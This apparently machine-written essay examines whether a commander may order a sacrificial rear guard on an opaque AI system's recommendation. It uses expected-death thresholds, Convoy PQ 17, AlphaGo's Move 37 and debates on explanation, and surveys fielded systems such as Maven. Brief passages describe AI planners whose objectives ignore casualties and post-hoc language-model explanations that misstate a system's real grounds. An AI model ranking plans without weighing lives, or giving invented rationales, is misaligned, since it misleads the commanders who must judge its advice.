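# Sacrificing troops on an AI recommendation that cannot be checked

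## The decision, and the systems that now advise commanders

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions that a human may accept, change or reject. Armed forces use such systems mostly to find and rank targets, but have also begun to use them to help draft plans. When a system recommends a plan in which some of the soldiers carrying it out would die, and the commander cannot check the system's reasoning before she has to act, she must still decide how far to rely on the recommendation.

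### The crossing case

A brigade of 3,000 soldiers is withdrawing to a new line with the enemy close behind. Its route passes a small river crossing. The decision-support system at brigade headquarters recommends leaving one company of 120 soldiers to hold the crossing until everyone else is clear, because it predicts that the main enemy attack will come there.

Nobody on the staff can see why. The intelligence officer has read the same reports and thinks the crossing is unimportant. The staff expects about 80 of the company's 120 soldiers to die, because the company would be behind a departing brigade with no support and probably no way out. But if the system is right and the crossing is left empty, the enemy will come over it and attack the side of a column strung out along a road. The column is still moving, and the commander cannot check the calculation that produced the recommendation.

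The case is fictional, numbers included. In a real headquarters the recommendation, the staff's disagreement and the expected deaths would rarely be so plain.

The system is recommending a sacrifice order, which is an order given for the sake of others or of the mission that the officer giving it expects to kill many of those who carry it out. Almost any order in combat puts soldiers at risk, but the officer usually expects most of them to come back. Armies have long used rear guards, and a human planner could have proposed this one. The commander could then have asked him what he had seen. He might have pointed to bridging equipment on the far bank, or to a track missing from the map, and she could have judged whether that was reason enough to sacrifice 80 lives. The system gives her only a place, a unit and a prediction.

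The philosopher Thomas Simpson describes nearly this situation in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. In one of his examples of a surprising recommendation, the system proposes putting a lot of combat power at a location that the commander and her staff think is unimportant but the system rates as key terrain (ground that gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it). She can see the risks but cannot easily see the benefit. If she follows her own judgment, she will be able to defend the decision by accepted military standards. But she may also pass up a decisive advantage, because the system's most valuable advice, which has what Simpson calls "unpredictable brilliance", is advice her staff would never have produced.

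Hill and Blair (2025), of the US Army War College and US Army Cyber Command, call this the "AI-command dilemma" in *Alien Oracles*. Their commanders can act on recommendations that they neither fully understand nor intuitively trust, or reject them and risk defeat by an adversary who uses AI. Simpson's commander loses an opportunity by refusing, whereas Hill and Blair are concerned with how refusals add up in competition between armies. An army can survive one commander's refusal at one crossing, but if its commanders refuse every time, it may lose to an army whose commanders do not.

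Hill and Blair's historical model is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses S. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines, against the orthodoxy of the time. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. The example favours their argument because Grant's plan worked, and reckless plans that failed would support the opposite case. Sherman also knew and trusted Grant, as Hill and Blair note, whereas the brigade commander has at best a record of the system's past performance. Both accounts also assume that these systems will sometimes be right where experienced officers are wrong. Their evidence comes largely from games such as Go and StarCraft, with some simulated air combat in Simpson's case, and it is unclear how far it applies to a river crossing.

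Simpson adds that a plan well outside the range human commanders would choose nearly always moves risk from some of a force's own people to others, which the competitive framing tends to hide. One group is safer because it now belongs to a larger formation or has a larger reserve behind it, and another group is in more danger as a result. The shift may be justified, and it may lower the risk to the force as a whole, but the people it endangers may never learn that it happened. At the crossing, the company would know that it was staying behind, but it might not know that its own staff would have taken it along.

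### Where a system enters the work of a headquarters

A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out which units do what, where and when. Producing these plans is a large part of a headquarters staff's job. No commander can absorb all the information that bears on a decision, so armies divide the work, according to an article on AI and staff design in the online magazine War on the Rocks. One section follows the enemy, while others follow the state of friendly units, the ground, and supplies of fuel and ammunition. Each keeps a "running estimate", which turns its share of the raw information into a judgment the commander can use. Planners use these estimates to draft several courses of action, test them against possible enemy responses, and present them to the commander with a recommendation. She picks one, alters it or sends the planners back to work. The staff then writes the orders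 and follows how the units carry them out.

Software has helped with parts of this decision for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older tools from newer ones by how they reach an output. Older tools follow fixed rules and always give the same answer to the same input. For example, a tool might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and it is often hard for anyone to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human's role in the decision, and they find many instances where the software seems to weaken that role.

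In the crossing case, the software has done several of the staff's jobs in sequence. It has fused intelligence, combining drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports into one picture of who is where. It has then used that picture to predict what the enemy will do, and has generated and ranked courses of action in response. A mistake in an early step affects every step after it. If the software counts decoy vehicles near the crossing as real, its prediction will be wrong, and so will a plan that fits the prediction perfectly.

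*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in Air Force experiments in 2025, two vendors' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, about 300 for each problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. Nobody reads 300 plans during a withdrawal, so the commander sees only the top few, and the ranking has already determined much of the choice. A second War on the Rocks article, on the oversight of AI targeting, uses the name "triage trap" for this.

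Much then depends on what the ranking rewards. Simpson points out that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. In Go this hardly matters. But if the brigade's system ranks plans by the chance that the brigade as a whole gets away, and gives no separate weight to casualties, it would recommend leaving the company at the crossing to raise that chance by one percentage point. The recommendation on the screen would look the same as one based on a gain of fifty points.

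Developers want to add simulation to the sequence. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes Thunderforge, a planning project at the American company Scale AI, in which software agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and much of it describes what the product will do in the future. A brigade in retreat may also be unable to wait overnight for the results.

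### Advice on targets and advice on one's own troops

Most of what the public knows about military AI advice concerns which building, vehicle or person to strike. Evidence about targeting advice transfers poorly to advice on where to place one's own soldiers.

One difference is who dies because of a mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 Iranian civilians. US investigators think American forces probably fired it. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the brigade's system is wrong about the crossing, the mistake will kill the commander's own soldiers, whom she ordered to stay.

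The systems also have different things to get right. A system that nominates a building as a target has to identify what is there. It can get this badly wrong when the data are old, as with the Minab school, which had once stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from it by 2016. Still, somebody could go and check what is there at the time of the strike. To pick out the crossing, a system has to forecast the choice of an enemy commander who may not have made it yet and who wants to mislead anyone trying to predict it. Simpson thinks that a decision-support system's usefulness depends essentially on how well it represents and predicts an adversary's actions, and that training can never fully test this because the real enemy does not take part. The brigade commander could therefore infer rather little about a system's reliability on river crossings from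 a good record in targeting.

The two kinds of advice overlap. An option for striking a target usually names the aircraft or unit that will do it, so it also determines who takes the risk. Most of the systems now in service come closer to giving the second kind of advice than they did a year ago.

### What armed forces have fielded by late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the furthest along. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and the software company Palantir has since built it into a platform for running operations. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes it as an overlay that combines sensor data, satellite images, intelligence on enemy troops and information on troop deployments, then offers a commander options for dealing with a threat. During the war with Iran, Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning to it. By April the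 Pentagon was looking for a replacement for Claude, after a dispute with Anthropic over fully automated strikes and the tracking of US citizens. An officer who had learned how the system behaved in March could therefore later be working with a different model under the same name.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the campaign at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that defense officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb over 2,000 of these in the first 96 hours. These figures measure speed but not how often the system was right. When Newsmax's explainer appeared in April, the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance.

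Some of the wartime uses did concern the force's own troops. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had made American crews safer by cutting the time for passing threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The purpose of that advice was to keep the people who received it alive. Maven has since spread further, and an agreement of 1 October opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Marines already file their situation reports through it. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in September that Maven was expanding into force disposition (where one's own units are), modelling and simulation. A system with this information, a picture of the enemy and a way to simulate events has most of the parts it would need to recommend leaving a company at a crossing.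 Whether anyone has asked Maven for such a recommendation is not public.

Agent Network comes closer in its stated purpose. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced it on 25 June 2026 as a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department said commanders remain in charge of every decision. Accounts differ on what the options cover. Defense One (2026) called them targeting options, while MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported officials as saying that the network would recommend courses of action, with military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. The Pentagon's AI office leads it; according to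 Newsroom America, the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, noted that the network had yet to go through testing and operational evaluation at launch. The announcement is therefore much stronger evidence of what the Pentagon intends than of what any headquarters can do today.

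ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, has far more potential users and a more modest role. It became available on 31 August on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that more than 1.7 million people have used since December 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists planning among its intended uses, alongside policy, logistics and administration, but only for unclassified work. The plan for a brigade's withdrawal under attack would almost certainly be classified. A staff officer might use ChatGPT Mil to practise such planning, but under its present terms could not properly enter the real plan.

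Outside the United States, too, the public evidence is mostly about targeting. Israel has used systems including Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations, and Nadibaidze and colleagues also review systems reportedly used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. US Central Command reportedly used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against Houthi forces in Yemen. China is a partial exception. According to the War on the Rocks article on staff design, its procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. An army that buys a system for that reason presumably expects its officers to rely on the system's advice, including advice about their own units.

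No public account of these systems is known to show a commander ordering a sacrifice on a machine's recommendation, but such an order could have gone unreported. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, covered by Military Times, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than from governments. Reporters investigating strikes have had evidence such as satellite images, a crater and a list of the dead. The loss of a rear guard would leave them much less to go on, because rear guards also die in wars without AI, and the recommendation might exist only in a classified log. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that with more complex systems it can be hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about, even for investigators who have the log.

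## What it costs to follow wrong advice and to refuse right advice

The commander can err at the crossing by leaving the company behind when the main attack is coming somewhere else, or by taking it along when the attack is coming over the river. Soldiers die either way, and some die even if she chooses well. Estimating how likely the system's advice is to be right is a separate and harder problem. But she needs only rough estimates of the deaths in each case to work out beforehand how likely the advice would need to be right to justify following it.

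### The threshold

Suppose her staff gives her these figures for deaths across the whole brigade.

| | System right: main attack comes at the crossing | System wrong: main attack comes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the advice and leaves the company | 80 | 300 |
| She refuses and takes the company along | 200 | 40 |

If she follows the advice and it is right, the 80 dead are all from the company, and everyone else gets clear. If she follows it and it is wrong, the enemy attacks the column somewhere else while the column is a company short, and also cuts off the company. If she refuses and the system was right, the enemy comes over the unguarded crossing and attacks the column from the side. The staff's figure of 40 is its estimate for a fighting withdrawal with every unit in its place.

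The cost of wrongly following is the extra deaths from taking the advice when the system is wrong, so 300 − 40 = 260. The cost of wrongly refusing is the extra deaths from rejecting the advice when the system is right, so 200 − 80 = 120. Write *p* for the probability that the system is right. The expected deaths, meaning the average over many decisions just like this one, are then:

- if she follows: 80*p* + 300(1 − *p*)
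- if she refuses: 200*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

Following has the lower total when 120*p* is greater than 260(1 − *p*). If *a* is the cost of wrongly following and *b* the cost of wrongly refusing, the two options break even at

*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 260 / (260 + 120) ≈ 0.68

The threshold probability is the chance of the system being right at which following and refusing its advice lead to the same number of expected deaths. If the system has an 80% chance of being right, following leads to 124 expected deaths and refusing leads to 168, so the commander should leave the company behind. At 50%, following leads to 190 and refusing to 120, so she should take it along.

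The threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from following wrong advice to the harm from refusing right advice, so it would still be 0.68 if every number in the table were ten times larger. High stakes don't raise the threshold if both harms grow in proportion, even though people often feel that a decision about many lives calls for near certainty. The threshold rises when the harm from following wrong advice grows relative to the other. Suppose the company carries most of the brigade's anti-tank missiles, so that a column attacked without it would lose far more vehicles, and the deaths from following wrong advice come to 900. Then *a* is 860 and the threshold rises to 860/980, or 0.88.

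That change came from revising one estimate, and the staff can't know any of the four precisely. If the estimates come from the decision-support system, the same mistake about the enemy could distort both the table and the forecast.

### Whether caution favours refusing

In both versions of the table, wrongly following the advice is worse than wrongly refusing it, but this may not be true of opaque advice in general. The argument for refusing when in doubt is that the sacrifice is nearly certain, whereas the benefit is only a forecast, and that the commander can't bring the company back once the enemy has surrounded it.

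But refusing also kills people, and sometimes it kills more. Suppose that an enemy who gets over the crossing could cut the road and trap half the brigade, so that refusing right advice would lead to 1,500 deaths instead of 200. If following wrong advice still leads to 300 deaths, the threshold falls to 260/1,680, or about 0.15. At a 20% chance that the system is right, the expected deaths are 256 from following and 332 from refusing. The commander ought to leave the company in place even though the advice is probably wrong, for much the same reason that people leave a building when an unreliable fire alarm goes off.

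Irreversibility also applies on both sides, since the deaths in an ambushed column are as final as the deaths at the crossing. Refusing does keep the company available, which is useful if it could still get back to the crossing in time. The table should account for that benefit with a lower figure for refusing when the system is right.

Losses that end a campaign need to be weighed separately from the number of deaths. For a brigade of 3,000, losing 900 soldiers may be much more than three times as bad as losing 300, because it can probably still hold the new line after losing 300 and perhaps can't after losing 900. This is a good reason to be wary of whichever choice could lead to ruin. In the version with the anti-tank missiles, that choice is following the advice, and in the version with the cut road, it is refusing it.

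An enemy can learn how a commander treats her system's advice. If she always rejects surprising recommendations, he can attack where only a surprising plan would have stopped him. Simpson expects both sides to keep adapting during a war, so the plans that work will keep changing, and some will again look wrong to experienced officers. Hill and Blair worry about armies that refuse every time. As a rough estimate from these figures, each refusal when the system has an 80% chance of being right leads to 44 more expected deaths than following the advice. An enemy can also exploit a commander who always follows the advice, by placing decoys near a useless crossing so that her system recommends fighting for it.

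So the asymmetry has to be worked out case by case. Still, the intuition that sacrifice orders need more confidence than other advice has some merit. Whether an AI or a human planner proposes a plan, the more soldiers it kills even when it works, the less there is to lose by turning it down. If holding the crossing would kill 10 soldiers instead of 80, the loss from wrongly refusing would be 190 lives, and the confidence threshold would drop from 0.68 to 0.58.

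### When the probability is itself unknown

One possible rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, recommend a version of this rule for command decisions at every level. Their method is to list the options and the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, decide how much it is worth, and compare the options by adding up the values of their results, weighted by likelihood. They claim that this gives the best results in the long run, not a good result every time.

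The company at the crossing doesn't get a long run, but the army makes many such decisions, so a rule that loses fewer soldiers on average is worth having. A harder objection is that the rule needs a probability. Suppose the commander's best guess is 0.7, but she would not be surprised by any figure from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.7, following the recommendation leads to 146 expected deaths and refusing it leads to 152, so under the rule she should follow it. It would be strange to send a company to its death over a difference of six when the probability is so uncertain.

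She could instead ignore the probability and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, following leads to 300 deaths and refusing to 200, so she refuses. This rule has some appeal when she knows nothing about the odds, or when one of the outcomes would destroy the brigade. But she would refuse even if she were 99% sure that the system was right, when following would lead to about 82 expected deaths and refusing to about 198. Her choice also depends heavily on which outcomes are included in the table. If the table included the figure of 1,500 for a cut road, she would leave the company even if that outcome had only a 1% chance.

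A compromise can be based on ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for preferring known odds to unknown ones. Many people, for example, would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red than from one whose mixture they don't know. Under a common rule based on this aversion, the commander judges each option by the least favourable probability that the advice is right, within the range she considers credible. That probability is 0.5 for following the advice, which gives 190 expected deaths, and 0.9 for refusing it, which gives 184, so she refuses by a margin of six expected deaths.

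The main objection is that her best guess still favours following the advice, so refusing it because she is unsure of that guess can be expected to lose more lives. She also has to decide where the range ends, and she has no firmer basis for 0.5 and 0.9 than she had for 0.7. The same unknown fact, where the enemy will attack, determines the deaths in both rows of the table, so it would be a mistake to treat the machine's advice as the urn with the unknown mixture and the staff's plan as the familiar one. If nobody can put a number on the system's reliability at river crossings, quite possibly nobody has put one on the intelligence officer's either.

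In practice the commander can often avoid choosing between these rules. If her whole range lies above the threshold, say from 0.75 to 0.9, expected deaths and ambiguity aversion both favour following, and only the strict worst-case rule does not. If the whole range lies below it, all three favour refusing on the original table. Expected deaths seem the best starting point, with the range as a check on how far to rely on the result. When the range includes values on both sides of the threshold and her best guess is close to it, as with 0.7, the expected deaths are nearly equal and give her little reason to prefer either option. She can then reasonably decide on other grounds, including who would bear the risk.

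### What the system counts as a cost

So far the commander has been using her own table. The system ranked its plans by its own objective, which may not match her table even if both are used with the same forecast of the enemy.

AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, and other programs have similarly narrow objectives. Simpson mentions that AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess, will give up its queen for a positional advantage that helps it later, because the queen matters only as far as it improves the chance of winning. In simulated air combat, an AI pilot strongly tended to fly straight at its opponent and fire, a manoeuvre so dangerous that human pilots are not allowed to practise it. Nobody dies in a simulation, so a system trained in one learns to take the pilot's life into account only if its designers make that part of its objective.

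At the crossing, a system that ranks plans only by the brigade's chance of getting away would have a different threshold from the commander's. Suppose the brigade fails to get away if she follows wrong advice or refuses right advice, and gets away otherwise. The system then treats both mistakes as equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. When the probability is between 0.5 and 0.68, it will recommend leaving the company, although a commander who fully accepted its forecast and judged by expected deaths would refuse. At 0.6, for example, following the recommendation leads to 168 expected deaths and refusing it leads to 136. The commander could infer from the recommendation only that the probability had passed the system's threshold, and she needs to know whether it has passed hers.

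She may care about getting the brigade away too, of course, and not only about the number of dead. Say she would accept 200 deaths to prevent the brigade from arriving unfit to hold the new line. The effect on her threshold depends on which mistake would cause that failure:

| The brigade fails to arrive fit to fight | Cost of wrongly following | Cost of wrongly refusing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
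| In neither case (deaths only) | 260 | 120 | 0.68 |
| Only if she refuses right advice | 260 | 320 | 0.45 |
| Only if she follows wrong advice | 460 | 120 | 0.79 |
| After either mistake | 460 | 320 | 0.59 |

In the bottom row, the threshold approaches 0.5 as the commander values the mission more. A system that ignores casualties therefore gives the same advice as a commander who would accept any number of deaths for the mission. Some missions may be worth a great many lives, but the software's designers should not decide that by leaving casualties out of the calculation.

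DeWees and colleagues propose a remedy in which machines generate the options and estimate the probabilities, and commanders express their values as points. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points for sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and subtracts 500 for each fighter jet lost. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two at the loss of two fighters. If she isn't, the points are wrong and she should change them. They want her to assign points to her own people's lives too, and to record that she judged a target worth, for example, a 12% chance of a pilot's death.

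This is better than leaving the values implicit, because a commander who had entered her own figures would at least know why the system recommended sacrificing the company. But people's attitudes to risk change with how a choice is worded, as DeWees and colleagues note, so the value she gives "soldiers saved" may not match the value she gives "soldiers lost". Fixed points also make the tenth fighter worth the same as the first, which can't be right for a force that is running out of fighters. The proposal also allows commanders to set values in advance so that machines can act quickly, but how much the crossing matters depends on the state of the brigade that night, which nobody knew when they entered the points.

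Research systems tend to report costs in more aggregated form. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner in which several language-model agents draft a plan and a simulation tests it. Compared with a single language model planning in one step, the planner raised mission success by 19.4% and cut average "operational cost" by 41.7%. Before relying on a score like that, a commander would want to know how much of the reduction came from fewer dead soldiers rather than less fuel or fewer wrecked vehicles. Whether anyone may add up and trade off lives this way at all is a moral question, and no scoring method can answer it.

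### Convoy PQ 17

In July 1942 a British admiral rejected advice he could not confirm, because rejecting it seemed safer. The advice was right, and his decision led to the loss of most of a convoy.

Convoy PQ 17 had left Iceland on 27 June with war supplies for the Soviet Union. By the evening of 4 July it had lost three ships and still had about 800 miles to go to Arkhangelsk. In London, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, feared that the German battleship *Tirpitz* had left her anchorage at Altafjord in northern Norway to attack the convoy. According to *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17* (Vego, 2016), Norman Denning of the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre told Pound he believed *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. His evidence was mostly the absence of signs that she had sailed. The Germans had not warned their submarines to keep clear of the convoy, their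 radio traffic showed nothing unusual, and the British and Russian submarines off the North Cape had reported no sightings.

Pound asked whether Denning could assure him that *Tirpitz* was still in Altafjord. Denning said no, because he would know only after she had left. Pound ordered the convoy to scatter, so each merchant ship would head for port on its own course while the cruisers withdrew. *Tirpitz* had not sailed, but German aircraft and submarines attacked the separated ships over the following days. Vego counts 22 lost of the 34 merchant ships that had tried to get through. Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited site, gives 153 merchant sailors killed, though its total of 24 ships sunk is higher than Vego's.

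A rough table in ships shows what Pound was choosing between, with about 30 still afloat when he gave the order.

| | *Tirpitz* attacks | *Tirpitz* does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy scatters | about 20 lost | about 20 lost |
| Convoy stays together | about 30 lost | about 8 lost |

The 20 is the number of ships actually lost after scattering. The 30 reflects Pound's fear that *Tirpitz* would sink the whole convoy, and the 8 is the number that the previous convoy, PQ 16, lost to aircraft and submarines. Wrongly scattering therefore loses 12 more ships than staying together, and wrongly staying together loses 10 more than scattering, so scattering makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 12/22, or about 55%. This is generous to Pound, because it assumes that *Tirpitz* would add nothing to the losses of a scattered convoy. In *A Bloody Business*, a review of a new history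 of the convoy, Rear Admiral Liardet (2026) judges that the actual losses were probably as bad as a fight with *Tirpitz* would have caused. If so, scattering would have saved no ships, and no probability of an attack could have justified it.

The 20 comes from hindsight. Pound and his staff thought the ships' chances would improve the more widely they spread out. HX 84 in 1940, the only earlier convoy ordered to scatter, had 37 ships and a single escort and lost only five, including the escort. But HX 84 had the open Atlantic to scatter into, and no aircraft or submarines were attacking it. Pound's ships had ice to the north and German airfields to the south. Pound had also been warned. According to Liardet, when he raised the idea before the convoy sailed, Admiral Sir John Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, thought it would be "sheer bloody murder". So Pound's estimate of the losses from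 scattering was at least as serious a mistake as his estimate of where *Tirpitz* was, and he could have corrected it without better intelligence about the enemy.

Pound's question to Denning had much the same effect as the worst-case rule. Denning could not give an assurance, but he could say a good deal about likelihood. He told Pound that *Tirpitz* would not leave in the next few hours, and that the Admiralty would learn of her sailing within four to six hours. Pound wanted short factual answers and gave Denning no chance to explain his reasoning. Unlike the commander at the crossing, Pound had an adviser who could have given him reasons.

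He also had more than two options. The convoy could have turned back for a time towards the Home Fleet, which Tovey preferred and the Admiralty's own instructions had allowed for. A table with only two rows can make a choice look forced when it isn't. The crossing may also have an option that the table leaves out, such as a smaller rear guard with vehicles to escape in.

None of these criticisms depends on where *Tirpitz* turned out to be. She sailed the next day, once Hitler gave permission, and turned back that evening after Allied submarines and aircraft sighted her. If she had sailed a day earlier, Pound's order might now look inspired, but he would have known no more when he gave it. Vego calls the decision "perhaps understandable" but not sound, and his strongest reasons were available that night: lone merchant ships were known to be easy prey for aircraft and submarines, and the convoy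 could have withdrawn.

Judging a machine's plan requires the same care. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available and that a successful one may have rested on a chance correlation. If the commander leaves the company when the system has an 80% chance of being right, one time in five the main attack will come elsewhere and about 300 of her soldiers will die. An inquiry would find the dead and a recommendation that nobody could explain. To judge her fairly, it would also need her estimates of the deaths, the probability she had reason to accept and the other plans she considered, preferably in a record she made before the attack.

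## Opacity, and whether a commander needs an explanation

Pound could have asked Denning for his reasons, but the commander at the crossing cannot get an explanation from the system. Whether she may act on its prediction therefore depends partly on whether she needs an explanation, or only good evidence that the system tends to be right.

### What makes a recommendation opaque

A recommendation is opaque when the commander cannot inspect or verify its actual grounds in the time available. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe the result. A prediction can therefore be opaque to a commander who must decide tonight, even if an engineer could understand it after a month of study.

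Secrecy can look the same to the commander. Suppose the prediction rests on an intercepted call that nobody in the brigade is cleared to know about. Somebody is withholding the grounds but could release them. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", as opposed to cases where the developers don't know the grounds either, or could never find them out. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions software that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The vendor keeps it secret, though its documentation suggests that the model is simple enough to follow.

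Complexity often causes opacity, though not always. The movement timetable for a brigade of 3,000 is complex, but a patient officer could check every line of it. A large neural network has too many connections for anyone to do the same. Wood and Rebera (2026) add, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

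Predictability is also different from understandability, and *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a United Nations study of military AI, treats the two separately. A system that recommended a rear guard at every river would be easy to predict even if nobody knew why it did so. Uncertainty is different again. We can understand why a die has a one in six chance of landing on four without knowing how the next throw will land. Similarly, a commander who could read every step of the system's calculation would still be uncertain where the enemy will attack. Some of the discomfort with opaque advice is therefore doubt about the enemy, which no explanation would remove.

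When the commander asks "why the crossing?", she may want the actual grounds for the prediction, which are the inputs and processing that produced it. She may settle for a plausible account, such as a paragraph about the terrain that a language model writes after the prediction is made. Or she may want evidence of reliability, such as the system's record on similar forecasts. The paragraph about the terrain is the easiest of these to supply and to mistake for something better. Hill and Blair compare such accounts to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which satisfies the child but has nothing to do with how the presents got there.

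### Move 37

Simpson's case for taking incomprehensible advice seriously begins with the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge, where players do not normally play one. One commentator called it unthinkable. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, later said the move was a shock because humans never play it: "It's just bad; we don't know why". AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game, and Fan Hui came to see it as connecting all the stones played before it.

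The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unlikely a human was to play the move, not how good the move was. A losing move can be just as unlikely. A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, and most of those that no professional would consider are presumably bad. An observer who knew only that the move was strange would have been justified in calling it a mistake. The reason to hesitate was that AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui and won the first game against Lee.

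Simpson thinks a commander will be in the same position. She cannot assess a surprising recommendation by the accepted principles of military planning, because it runs against them, so she can rely only on what she knows about the system's general reliability. Hill and Blair go further and propose that the more creative an AI's strategic judgment is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand when she receives it. They argue that this is because systems trained purely for performance develop rules of thumb that nobody designed for human understanding. Besides move 37, they cite AlphaStar, a program whose tactics in the video game StarCraft II struck top players as "unimaginably unusual".

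Go is well suited to testing such ideas because its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the score determines who won. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, all of them real games of Go. An army has no comparable stock of real withdrawals, and simulated ones are only as good as their assumptions about the enemy. Simpson also cites Libratus, a program that beats people at poker with bets that good players consider poor, so hidden information alone doesn't defeat his argument. But poker also has fixed rules and a computer can reproduce it exactly, while an enemy commander can do something that nobody thought to put in the simulation.

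Hill and Blair support the inverse relation with striking examples but no measurements, and it seems doubtful as a general law. A human planner's idea can be highly original and still become obvious once he points to a track that is missing from the map. Advice is likely to stay incomprehensible when it rests on a long calculation with no short summary, but that is a narrower claim. Even move 37 made sense to Fan Hui afterwards, although a commander would need to understand a recommendation before acting on it.

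Even if brilliant advice is hard to understand, difficulty is not evidence of brilliance. A system that had counted decoys as real vehicles would also recommend holding a crossing that nobody on the staff thought important. Most surprising advice may result from errors like this, and the commander can't tell by looking at it. She would need to know how often the system is right when it surprises people, which is harder to estimate than how often it is right overall.

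### The argument for requiring an explanation

Many people feel that nobody should send soldiers to their deaths for reasons she cannot state. Set out as an argument, the thought is something like this:

1. A commander may give a sacrifice order only if she is justified in believing that it will serve its purpose.
2. She is justified in believing this on a system's advice only if she understands the system's grounds for it.
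3. She does not understand the grounds of an opaque recommendation.
4. So she may not give a sacrifice order on the strength of an opaque recommendation.

Few would deny that an order to sacrifice troops must rest on a justified belief. The recommendation at the crossing is opaque by assumption, so the dispute is over whether the commander must understand the recommendation for that belief to be justified.

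Philosophers of medicine have argued about this for years, because doctors already use systems that classify scans by methods nobody can follow. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes two problems. The "justification problem" is that a clinician who cannot understand how a system reached its output is not justified in accepting it. The "reconciliation problem" is that when a doctor and an opaque system disagree, the doctor has no rational way to settle the disagreement, because she can't compare the system's reasons with her own. The second problem may be more pressing at the crossing, since the intelligence officer has read the same reports as the system and thinks it is wrong.

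Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not the believer can explain how the source works. Most people who trust a thermometer, for example, could not describe the physics. Durán (2025) applies this view to software in *Beyond transparency*. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output, even if the algorithm's workings are hidden, as long as the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time.

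The best examples for the reliabilist side come from medicine. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and statins without understanding how they helped, and that clinical trials justified this. *Putting explainable AI in context* discusses the view of the philosopher London, who argues that opaque algorithms are not very different from the rest of medicine, where knowledge of causes is often incomplete. He thinks patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. Grote and Berens object that these systems are dangerous because they find correlations without causes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that, in principle, developers could replace any opaque model with an interpretable one. London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Rudin's objection is a good one to raise with whoever buys the brigade's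 software, but it doesn't help a commander who has to use the system she already has.

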